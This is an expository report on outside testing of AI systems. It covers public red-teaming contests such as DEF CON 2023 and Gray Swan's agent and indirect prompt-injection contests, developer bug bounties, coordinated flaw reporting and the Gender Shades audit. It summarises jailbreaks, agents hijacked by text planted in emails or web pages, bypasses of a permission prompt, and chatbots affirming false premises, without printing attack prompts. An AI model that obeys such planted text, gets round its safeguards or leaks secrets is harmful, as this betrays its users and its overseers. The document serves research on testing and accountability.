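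Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a model may seem to work well for a group only because the dataset lacks typical members of it. An entrant could collect better data, but the company would have no hold-out records from the new source to check the fix against. The dataset may also lack the facts that would best predict outcomes for a group. Unlike the absence of typical members, this gap shows up as error that stays high however many people try to reduce it, so the company can at least tell that it needs to collect more information.

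Some harms aren't prediction errors. When Twitter's software had to crop one of two colleagues out of a photograph, there was no correct label for either of them. Even where correct labels exist, a simple error rate counts labeling a person "gorilla" the same as mistaking a cat for a dog. The mathematics allows a company to give worse mistakes more weight, but someone has to decide how much each mistake should count. Affected people may also object to the system's purpose, and no choice of g and h can express that objection.

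The guarantee also does no good if the company declines to install the fixes, and it may have good reasons to decline. Running strangers' models is a security risk. The 2023 competition handled this by isolating submissions from the internet and scanning them for suspicious code. The organizers also knew every entrant and could lower the grade of anyone who sent malicious code. In lending or hiring, a list that sends men and women to different models could break American discrimination law, although fixes of this kind brought the largest gains in the 2022 trial.

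An outsider with suitable data can still build a pair without the company's help by testing f through the public product. Publishing the pair would strongly rebut a company's claim that the problem is too hard to solve. But building one takes far more work than reporting a fault, and the company could reply that its users differ from the people in the outsider's data. Many AI developers also have no place for outsiders to send the fix. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting, notes that many of their bounty programs focus on security and exclude bias and fairness.

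Companies also use related methods on their own. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes software that corrects hundreds of models in use at Meta. It aims for multicalibration, meaning that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies within each group as well as overall. For instance, about 70% of the cases in each group given a 70% probability should turn out positive. The software trains decision trees to find where a model's probabilities are wrong, adjusts those probabilities, and repeats until results on held-back data stop improving.

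MCGrad clearly beat a standard correction method on 24 of 27 models in live tests. Meta also had a commercial reason to adopt it, since it improved a common measure of predictive accuracy for 88.7% of more than 120 models. Earlier methods required engineers to list the groups in advance, which they often found difficult. People in badly served groups could have helped with that list, but Meta automated the search and takes no submissions from outsiders.

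## Games and public red-teaming contests

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. Tricking a chatbot takes only words, not the data and programming skill needed to build a better model for a bounty. In August 2023, the hacker conference DEF CON held a red-teaming contest in which players tried to talk chatbots into misbehaving. Michigan Public (2023) met a community-college student who had come just for the contest.

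Games also give quick feedback, since a player sees the chatbot's reply within seconds and can try again at once. A leaderboard gives people a reason to keep going. Cody Ho, the Stanford student who won the DEF CON contest, called it "just really fun".

In contests like DEF CON's, participants report faults that developers can study. Other games, such as ImageNet Roulette, are meant to show the public how a system classifies people.

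### Chatbots at DEF CON

Humane Intelligence organized the DEF CON contest with the conference's AI Village and SeedAI, an advocacy group. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part over two and a half days. Players tested language models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. They had 50 minutes to attempt as many of 21 tasks as they could, and the top three each won a graphics card worth about $4,500.

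Players submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had succeeded. The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which the graders accepted 2,702 (42%). The table combines conversation counts from the slides with success rates from The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* (2024).

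| What the player had to get from the chatbot | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden credit card number | 2,350 | More than half |
| Faulty math | 1,668 | 76% |
| An invented place, such as a fake ocean | 1,069 | 61% |
| A false statement about American law | 435 | 45% |
| Unequal treatment caused by overcorrecting for bias | 191 | 40% |
| A claim that some group of people is less valuable | 773 | 24% |
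| Excuses for human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

Players submitted only the conversations they thought they had won, so the 76% doesn't measure how often the chatbots got sums wrong. Across all the tasks, about 15% of conversations led to an accepted submission.

Well-known tricks mostly failed, and one had no success in 580 tries. The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a mistake, a problem an ordinary user could run into without trying. One player asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it isn't, and got an answer about its large reserves of ore. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate attacks and more about chatbots confirming users' false beliefs.

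The organizers planned to publish their report in February 2024 but released it on April 3, nearly eight months after the contest. Its authors included employees of Cohere and Google, and the participating companies reviewed it before publication, though the authors describe their analysis as independent.

The published conversations did not identify the companies. Some had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied complete systems with extra safeguards, so a ranking would have been unfair. But without names, the results put no particular company under pressure. The executive summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), suggests that developers use the data as a benchmark but mentions no repairs by any of the eight companies. Fortune (2023) warned during the contest that fixing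 the flaws would take time and millions of dollars.

### Harmless prompts, harmful pictures

Adversarial Nibbler is a contest for testing image generators. Google researchers set it up with several universities and MLCommons, an AI benchmarking group. Players look for prompts that seem harmless but produce sexual, violent or bigoted pictures. A filter that only checks the wording of a request tends to miss such prompts.

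*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round of a public red-teaming contest, held from July to October 2023. Players typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, without knowing which model had made each one. Players who found a harmful picture recorded the type of harm, the group it targeted and how the prompt had worked, then rewrote the prompt to describe the picture accurately.

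Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted a total of 1,518 pairs of prompts and pictures. Five professional raters then checked each pair. Players marked 821 pictures as sexually explicit, and at least three of the five raters did so for 769. For stereotypes and bias, the players' count was 407 and the raters' was 3.

Quaye and colleagues think this happened because people's backgrounds strongly influence what they see as a stereotype. The scoring may also have contributed, since players earned more if their submissions covered different types of failure. Either way, a developer who fixed only what most raters confirmed would ignore nearly all the reports of bias. WeAudit's checkers had the same difficulty with a few of the complaints they reviewed.

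The contest also exposed a weakness in automatic safety checks. Software classed about 10% of the submitted pictures as safe even though most human raters called them unsafe. The organizers released the data so developers could test their own models and filters, but reported no change to the models that players had tested.

The organizers also chose not to publish results for each model, because they wanted to find new kinds of harm rather than rank products, and did not want to show malicious users which model was easiest to exploit. The companies could also change their models and filters during the contest without telling anyone, which would have made a comparison unreliable.

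### A month of attacks on AI agents

Later contests were much larger. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one on AI agents from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with the UK government's AI Security Institute as main sponsor. According to Gray Swan (2025), players made 1.8 million attempts to push 22 models into 44 kinds of forbidden behavior, such as revealing secrets or misusing their tools. About 62,000 attempts succeeded. According to Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming*, nearly 2,000 people played, and 161 of them shared $171,800 in prizes.

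Success rates ranged from 1.47% of conversations for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. Even the lower rate is not very reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 1.47% chance of success, an attacker would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because players differ in skill and learn from their failures.

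Gray Swan published a ranking about a month after the contest but kept seven of the models anonymous at their developers' request. The sponsoring developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, received the full set of attacks for testing their next models. Gray Swan did not report any fixes by these developers.

OpenAI says that red-teaming exercises with human testers yield valuable examples of successful attacks, but too few, and with too little variety, to make a model more robust through training. It therefore built GPT-Red, an automated tester that attacks its models during training. This changed how OpenAI develops its models, but OpenAI attributes the change to the limited output of human testers, not to a particular fault that players found.

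Gray Swan also ran a contest on attacks hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as emails and web pages. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 players made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on openly available models, and the British and American government institutes received all the attacks.

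*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published by the American institute CAISI, reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones. A developer could therefore learn from attacks on a competitor's model, but the organizers do not share attacks on one company's closed model with another company. CAISI plans to use the competition data to improve its own tests.

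The organizers released the testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on an open model but on none of the closed ones. Publishing the rest could help criminals, but withholding them means that outsiders can't independently repeat the original attacks to check whether a company has fixed anything. They have to ask the organizers, who offer to run the full test on request.

### What the scores reward

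Players tend to choose tasks for the points or the fun. At DEF CON, they had more than eight times as many conversations about the hidden credit card number as about false information on citizens' rights, which could affect how someone votes or files taxes. The organizers presented the tasks in random order, so the gap probably reflects which tasks players preferred to try and retry.

One participant in Adversarial Nibbler tried about 7,161 prompts and supplied roughly 37% of all submissions. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, the top five players tied with 924 successes each and were ranked by speed. The identical totals suggest that they had run out of targets. If so, the first prize rewarded speed rather than a more serious discovery.

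Organizers have tried to solve this through scoring. In Adversarial Nibbler, five raters reviewed each submission, and the player earned 0.2 points for each rater who judged the prompt safe and the picture unsafe. The organizers multiplied the player's total by a creativity score, which rewarded variety. The enthusiast still dominated, so the organizers used random samples of 147 of that player's submissions for the analysis.

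OpenAI offered $500,000 in a 2025 contest to find flaws that nobody had identified before in two of its open models (Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*). The contest attracted over 5,900 participants (MCML, 2025, *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge*). Rewarding novelty discourages people from submitting the same trick many times, but a new flaw isn't necessarily harmful.

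DEF CON's 2024 contest required players to show statistically that a model had a flaw, instead of submitting a single bad reply, according to CSET (2024), a research center at Georgetown University. This brought the contest closer to a proper audit, but the extra work made it harder to join than the 2023 version.

Better scoring can't settle what counts as a fault. On tasks such as overcorrection, a company that has poorly documented what its model is supposed to do can reply that the model is working as intended. Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* reports that the conference's first *Hackers' Almanack* called public red teaming of AI models impossible because this documentation is so poor. That is too strong, since nobody needs documentation to know that a chatbot shouldn't reveal a hidden credit card number.

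### Who plays, and what they have to look at

A hacker conference doesn't attract a cross-section of the public, so DEF CON's organizers brought in 220 community-college students and others from groups that technology companies seldom consult. They made up about a tenth of the players. Adversarial Nibbler's organizers estimated from website traffic that 57.5% of participants were in North America and almost none were in Africa. They then started a campaign to recruit players in sub-Saharan Africa.

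In late 2024, Singapore's government and Humane Intelligence designed a contest to test four models for bias. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the participants were 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology. They first agreed on the biases that mattered most in each country. India's experts added caste to the list, and South Korea's added physical appearance. The scoring rewarded players for covering several types of bias and varying their prompts.

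The experts wrote prompts as ordinary users would, not as attackers, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of their findings. A single prompt was enough to produce 86.1% of these. Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4% of the accepted findings, and English prompts produced the rest. IMDA, the Singaporean agency in charge, treats this as a sign that safeguards work less well outside English, but notes that the testers' language skills influenced the result. An online round with 308 participants yielded another 1,887 findings. The experts averaged only six per country, too few to represent whole populations, but they found faults that a crowd in Las Vegas would probably have missed.

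Testers may also find the work upsetting. Park and colleagues point out that testers sometimes have to invent harmful scenarios as well as look at the results. Adversarial Nibbler's organizers gave players sources of support and a way to contact the team, and encouraged them to set limits on the harms they investigated. Contests on the same platform usually have players check one another's submissions, but the organizers gave that job to paid raters with access to specialized support. This protected the players but exposed the raters to much of the harmful material instead. Quaye and colleagues believe the raters were less diverse than the players.

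### Results that age

Developers may have changed or replaced a model before outsiders see the results, and the long wait for the DEF CON report left plenty of time for that. The contest also covered only text, while companies were already releasing tools for pictures, audio and video. The organizers acknowledge this limit in *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024).

Gray Swan's quick ranking shows that organizers can publish basic figures much faster than a full analysis. Dziemian and colleagues plan to run new contests and update their results every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. This keeps the test current but makes it harder to tell whether a particular model has improved, because the tasks and players also change. Rerunning old attacks can still show whether a known fault has returned, unless the developer has trained the new model on them.

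### Games that show how a system judges people

In Survival of the Best Fit, a browser game about hiring, the player runs a growing company. The player first chooses applicants by hand and then uses an algorithm that has learned from past hiring decisions, including their biases. The game shows how bias can enter a hiring system, but its applicants are invented, so it provides no evidence about any real product.

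For ImageNet Roulette, the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford trained a model on the "person" categories of ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labeled pictures that researchers had used for years to develop image recognition. Visitors uploaded photographs of themselves for the model to label. It called Barber "a person of no influence" (Barber, 2019), and it applied racial slurs to other people or labeled them rape suspects. In *ImageNet Roulette*, Paglen describes the project as a provocation that showed people the categories inside such datasets.

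ImageNet Roulette worked well as publicity because each player got a personal result to post. But Paglen and Crawford had built the model themselves, using only labels for people, so an insulting result did not show that any company's product would give the same answer. Most developers used a smaller part of ImageNet with 1,000 categories, only three of which described people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

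Within days of the project going viral, ImageNet's team announced that it would remove 600,040 pictures, about half of those in the "person" categories. Press reports linked the two events, but the dates suggest a different explanation. The headline of Ruiz's *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images* (2019), for instance, places the removal after the art project's exposure of racist bias. Most of the dates come from the team's own account, *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), and the date of the publicity comes from Euronews' *Everyday people* (2019).

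| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2018 | The ImageNet team begins a funded project to find and fix unfairness in the data |
| January 2019 | The team disables downloads of everything except the 1,000-category part |
| August 2019 | The team submits a paper on the problems and its remedies |
| September 16, 2019 | ImageNet Roulette attracts wide attention, shortly after an exhibition opens in Milan |
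| September 17, 2019 | The team announces the planned removal |

The clean-up began a year before the viral posts, so the posts can't have caused it. According to the tool's own page, *ImageNet Roulette*, the "person" categories were already offline for maintenance. The publicity may have led the team to announce its plans sooner or explain them to a wider audience, since the announcement came one day later, before the paper was out.

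Other outside criticism probably did play a part. Yang and colleagues cite Gender Shades, the audit of commercial face-analysis software, as evidence of unequal error rates when they explain why they examined the dataset. That audit appeared in 2018, the year their project began.

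## Developers' own bounty programmes and flaw reports

Contests last days or weeks, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept flaw reports all year and pay for some of them. Their programmes grew out of bug bounties and still mostly reward reports of security flaws. Someone who finds that a chatbot gives women worse career advice can usually report it to the company, but will rarely be paid.

### One report from start to finish

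Anthropic runs a bug bounty through HackerOne, under rules dated May 2026. Suppose a tester suspects that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, can open each other's uploaded files. A leak between accounts should qualify, because the scope covers Anthropic's infrastructure and code. She may not break into anyone else's account, so she creates two of her own with her HackerOne email address and labels her traffic with her HackerOne name. If she can open one account's file from the other, she must stop there, because testers may exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove it.

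A report to Anthropic has to include a working demonstration and steps that the company can repeat. Anthropic promises to acknowledge it within three business days. If two people report the same flaw, only the first gets a bounty, and several flaws with one underlying cause count as one. Researchers can't see what others have sent in, so they may work for days and earn nothing. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic was working on a general fix for ways to bypass the prompt that asks permission to run commands in Claude Code, its programming tool. It still welcomed reports of such flaws, but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the planned fix covered them.

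Payment for a new and correct report depends largely on how severe the flaw is. GitHub (2026), which hosts software code, pays members of the public $250 for a low-severity flaw and $10,000 for a critical one. Anthropic promises to fix confirmed flaws promptly "to the extent feasible" but sets no deadline.

Anthropic says it supports a tester's right to publish what she found and asks only to coordinate the timing. However, she may not tell anyone about the flaw until Anthropic agrees in writing. The rules refer her to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines but set no deadline of their own for Anthropic to agree.

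### What the companies pay for

Suppose the same tester finds that Claude suggests lower salaries for applicants with women's names. Her report would be out of scope, because this bounty excludes everything about the content of a model's answers, including invented facts, harmful content and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Anthropic gives an email address for reporting such safety problems but doesn't promise payment.

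The three companies also run programs for flaws specific to AI. OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, with payments of up to $7,500, as Quinn reported. It covers prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or email hijacks a user's AI agent. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* rewards universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of questions. Google announced its AI program in October 2025, with rewards of up to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The table also includes a three-month OpenAI campaign described in a forum post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*.

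| Program | What it pays for | Top payment | Biased or offensive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Only case by case, if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix |
| OpenAI, biological risk | A universal jailbreak that gets answers to five test questions | $25,000 | No |
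| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | $35,000 | No |
| Google, AI products | Harmful actions by AI products, leaks of private data, theft of a model | $30,000 | No |

Google sends complaints about hate speech to its ordinary feedback channels, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. The company does not pay for a prompt injection alone, but may pay if the injection makes a product do something harmful, such as leaking a user's email.

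OpenAI can pay far more for security flaws than for safety flaws, and it raised its security bounties in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company now pays up to $30,000 before bonuses for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, a ceiling it set in 2025. Bonuses for well-made reports and for regular contributors can bring the total to $172,000, about 23 times the maximum that OpenAI announced for safety flaws in March.

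In 2023 OpenAI said it had left model safety problems out of its first bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Google likewise told bug hunters that a reward program is the wrong format for problems with content, SecurityWeek reported. They have a point, since no single line of code makes a model suggest lower salaries for women, and an engineer can't fix that by correcting a few lines, as they could with a leak between accounts.

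Like bias, a universal jailbreak isn't a discrete bug, but OpenAI and Anthropic both pay people to find universal jailbreaks. They made the task manageable by setting fixed test questions and a standard for success. A company could do the same for bias by publishing several hundred pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and paying anyone who finds a type of job where the model's salary suggestions differ by more than a stated amount. Biological weapons could kill a great many people, which is a good reason to put them first but doesn't explain why bias gets no programme at all.

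OpenAI's threshold for prompt injection also excludes some serious flaws. According to its announcement, an attack must work at least half the time. An attack that works once in 20 attempts would not qualify, but a criminal who emailed it to 1,000 people with AI agents could expect about 50 successes. The forum post objects to the threshold for this reason, though it also quotes program rules under which OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the tester can show that the result was not a fluke.

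When the forum post appeared, OpenAI's safety program had rewarded only six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250. The post's author thinks this is most likely because the systems were already fairly robust. Alternatively, too few testers may have known about the program, or OpenAI may have rejected reports that deserved payment. OpenAI does not publish its reasons for accepting and rejecting reports, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

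### The flood of AI-written reports

In 2026, AI-generated reports began to overwhelm bounty programs. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, ended their bounty early in the year (Arntz, 2026, *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions*). Intel opened a new reporting program that pays nothing, reportedly for the same reason.

From July 27, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, cut its bug bounty payments to the public by at least half at every level and created a permanent invitation-only program with higher payments, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026).

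| Severity | Public program | Invitation-only program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A tester qualifies for the invitation-only programme with one critical finding, two of high severity, four of medium severity or seven of low severity. Newcomers to the public programme can send up to four reports, and more once their HackerOne record is good enough.

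CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reports that in March Google began to require stronger proof for reports to its open-source bounty program, because many AI-written ones described flaws that nobody could trigger or that hardly mattered. By early October, Google had stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in that program, saying that the vast majority of the automated submissions were invalid. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

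A hypothetical example shows why the flood of AI-written reports is hard to stop. Suppose an AI tool writes a report for $1, and one report in 50 earns the minimum bounty of $250. The sender makes an average profit of $4 per report, even though 98% are wrong. If checking each report takes $200 of an engineer's time, the company spends $10,000 in wages for every real flaw, as much as GitHub pays the public for a critical one. Limiting the sender to four reports reduces the expected profit to $16, which is hardly worth the effort.

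Filtering doesn't help when the reports are correct. Briefly's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* reports that HackerOne paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws in open-source software, because AI had shifted the balance between finding flaws and repairing them. The volunteers who maintain much of this software can't repair flaws as fast as testers with AI can find them.

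OpenAI raised its payments during the same flood of reports, but gives the largest bonuses to testers with a good record and to reports that help engineers develop a fix. GitHub is trying to attract the same people. A programme can probably stay open to everyone only if it makes bad reports hard to send or easy to reject.

Invalid reports are much easier to reject when they concern security flaws than when they concern bias. An engineer can rerun the file-leak demonstration in minutes and see whether the file opens. Checking the salary disparity takes hundreds of runs, and then someone has to decide whether the gap matters. Arntz suggests letting AI screen the reports and pass on only those it can validate. That should work for attacks that clearly succeed or fail. But it could reject reports of bias that only a small group understands, as a majority vote among WeAudit's paid checkers would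 have done.

A limit on the number of reports would do ordinary users little harm, because most participants in the Twitter audits that Li and colleagues studied posted only once. But almost none of those people could build the record that GitHub requires for its invitation-only program. If companies use similar programs to find harmful outputs, they will hear mostly from professionals and lose the varied experience that makes ordinary users good at finding them.

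### One flaw in several companies' models

A tester who reports a flaw to only one developer may leave it unfixed in other developers' systems. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarize a 2025 proposal by Longpre and 33 co-authors to address this problem. They note that a flaw in one general-purpose model is often present in similar ones. Developers train their models in similar ways on much of the same internet text, so the models can have the same biases and be vulnerable to the same tricks. CAISI found shared flaws when it tested AI agents, as did Alexander and colleagues.

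Companies also build products on other companies' models. If a bank's chatbot runs on a model from OpenAI, a flaw in the model may affect the bank's customers too. Companies often don't advertise whose model they use, so a tester who finds a flaw can't work out whom to warn.

The proposal begins with a standard report form. The tester records the system and the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the company policy it violates, and adds tags that help the recipient set priorities. For a faulty output, the authors recommend stating how often it occurs. A tester reporting the salary disparity might write that the model suggested a lower salary for the woman in 140 of 200 matched pairs. An engineer could check that figure, and it would also provide the kind of numbers that industry practitioners told Deng and colleagues they wanted. Many ordinary users would need help to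 produce such a figure.

Developers would promise not to sue testers who follow published rules. They would also offer bounties for safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security flaws, and replace the usual email address with a reporting system. Testers could use it to send reports anonymously and stay in contact while the company reproduced and fixed the flaw.

A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, including suppliers of training data, developers and the sites that distribute models. Five developers could share the cost of checking a report instead of each paying to check it. But a center that accepted reports from anyone would attract the same flood of reports as GitHub, and would need similar defenses.

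Shared flaws also complicate publication. Once one developer has repaired its model, a published account may show criminals how to attack the others. But waiting for every developer could take very long. If each of five developers had an independent 80% chance of finishing a repair within 90 days, the chance that all five would finish by then is only about a third. The center would therefore need a fixed deadline, with extensions for the most dangerous flaws, or the slowest developer could prevent every tester from publishing.

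### What testers still risk

Some people don't report flaws because they fear legal trouble. American courts have made it unlikely that anyone will be prosecuted for breaking a website's terms of service, and in 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. But HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). Someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias, for example, isn't looking for a security flaw in the usual sense.

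Researchers also face risks under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office reviews requests for exemptions every three years. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI to study bias and share their methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group, argued that the lack of clear protection probably discourages good-faith research. NTIA, a government agency that the Copyright Office must consult, also supported enabling such research.

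The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, refused the exemption in October 2024. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, had advised that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy still called the reasoning good news, because the Copyright Office had also clarified that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate the section. The next review began in June 2026, and the Copyright Office issued its proposed rules on October 28.

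If Perlmutter is right, an exemption would have helped testers less than a promise from the companies. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies implicitly threaten to ban researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. A banned researcher loses access to the model even though she has broken no law, and a change in copyright rules can't help her.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, and to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorized work. Adoption is voluntary, so the safe harbor protects researchers only when they test systems of companies that have adopted it.

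Anthropic's safe harbor rules out legal action against testers who follow its bounty policy in good faith, but Anthropic alone decides who has done so. The promise doesn't mention account bans, and it belongs to a policy on infrastructure and code, so a person testing Claude for bias can't be sure that it applies. An earlier version of OpenAI's bounty rules was clearer on this point, since it extended the safe harbor to research on model behavior that earned no reward. Longpre and his co-authors would go further and bar a company from acting against a tester without evidence that the tester broke the rules, which would help testers whose motives the company merely distrusts.

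### Who should receive the reports

Companies have good reasons to want reports sent to them first. They can find the cause in code and records that outsiders can't see, and only they can repair the model. They can also give testers better access than the public has. Anthropic, for instance, gives accepted participants in its model-safety program free use of a model with its latest safeguards. A private report also keeps a dangerous method away from criminals while the company fixes the flaw.

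Secrecy is easiest to defend for biological threats, where a published jailbreak could help someone build a weapon. But Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement also covers jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it permits disclosure. Without that permission, outsiders can't repeat the attack on a later model to see whether the fix lasted. Anthropic could let an independent laboratory run this test without publishing the method.

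The argument for secrecy is much weaker for bias. Telling the public that a chatbot suggests lower salaries for women gives criminals nothing to exploit, and it lets women discount the advice until the company repairs the model. A tester who keeps such a finding private also gives up the threat of publicity, and none of these companies regularly offers a bounty for it. She would do better to set the kind of deadline that Deng and colleagues suggest, perhaps a few weeks away, and publish then even if the company has not replied.

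## Scoring named companies and testing them again

In December 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru told IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii about faults in their face-analysis software and gave them a deadline. They then published each company's results under its name. In August 2018, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji tested the products again to see what had changed.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have applied the same approach to transparency since 2023. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores named AI developers on how much they tell the public, and the researchers repeat the scoring in later editions.

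### The Gender Shades audit

The products in the first audit classified people in photographs as men or women. The companies offered this feature to software developers to build into their own apps. Buolamwini and Gebru used it as any developer would, which let them test the model directly within its advertised use.

For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first had to find suitable photographs. They report that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing benchmark (a fixed set of test cases) and 86.2% of another. Darker-skinned women made up less than 8% of each, too few for errors on their photographs to have much effect on the overall error rate.

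Buolamwini and Gebru built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and skin color differs greatly between the African and Nordic countries. A dermatologist placed each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to sort skin into six types. The researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". They used skin type instead of race because racial categories vary between countries and people who call themselves Black can have very different skin tones.

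There were four groups: about 270 darker-skinned women, 320 darker-skinned men, 300 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. The highest error rate for that group was 34.7%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. No product got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong, which is about three people.

The portraits are easy to classify because people face the camera in even light, so errors on everyday snapshots could well be higher. But skin type is closely tied to country in this collection. About 97% of the darker-skinned people sat in African parliaments, so poorer photographs on those parliaments' websites could have caused some of the errors. Newer software did much better on the same pictures in the second test, which partly addresses this concern.

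### How the companies found out

Buolamwini and Gebru disclosed their results the way security researchers disclose software flaws. They ran their tests in May 2017, and on December 19 they sent the three companies the paper, with the companies' names removed, and a publication date. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on February 9, 2018. Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference on February 24 and released a video and a website for people who would not read the paper.

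The companies had seven weeks to respond before the findings became public. IBM used the time to prepare new results, which Buolamwini presented alongside her own. This was fair to IBM, and it also showed the public that a fix was possible when the other two companies had not yet released one.

Naming several companies was deliberate, because competitors can ignore a problem when an audit covers only one company. When three competitors appear in the same table, each has to worry that another will fix its product first.

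### The second test

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the measurement on August 21, 2018, using the same photographs. They added Amazon and a small face-recognition company, Kairos. In the table, the gap is the difference in percentage points between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
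| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. IBM had the smallest drop, from 34.7% to 17.0%.

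In August 2018, Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.37%, and Kairos's was 22.50%. Neither company misclassified any lighter-skinned men. These results were similar to those of the named companies 15 months earlier.

### Did naming cause the improvement?

Raji and Buolamwini conclude that the audit reduced disparities much more in the products it named than in the others. But nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's products in 2017, so nobody knows how much they had already improved by the time they were tested.

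Amazon and Kairos probably improved by less than the named companies did. To match even IBM's improvement of 17.7 points, Amazon would have had to start with an error rate of about 49% for darker-skinned women, which is hardly better than guessing, and Kairos with one of about 40%, which is worse than any product in the first audit.

With only five companies, the pattern could be a coincidence. If naming made no difference and the companies were otherwise alike, the three named ones would be the best three in one out of ten such studies. The companies also weren't alike. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed Gender Shades. Kairos's founder said he took the problem personally as a member of a minority, yet its product still had a large gap. This is weak evidence that awareness alone isn't enough, although Kairos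 was much smaller than IBM or Microsoft and may have had less data.

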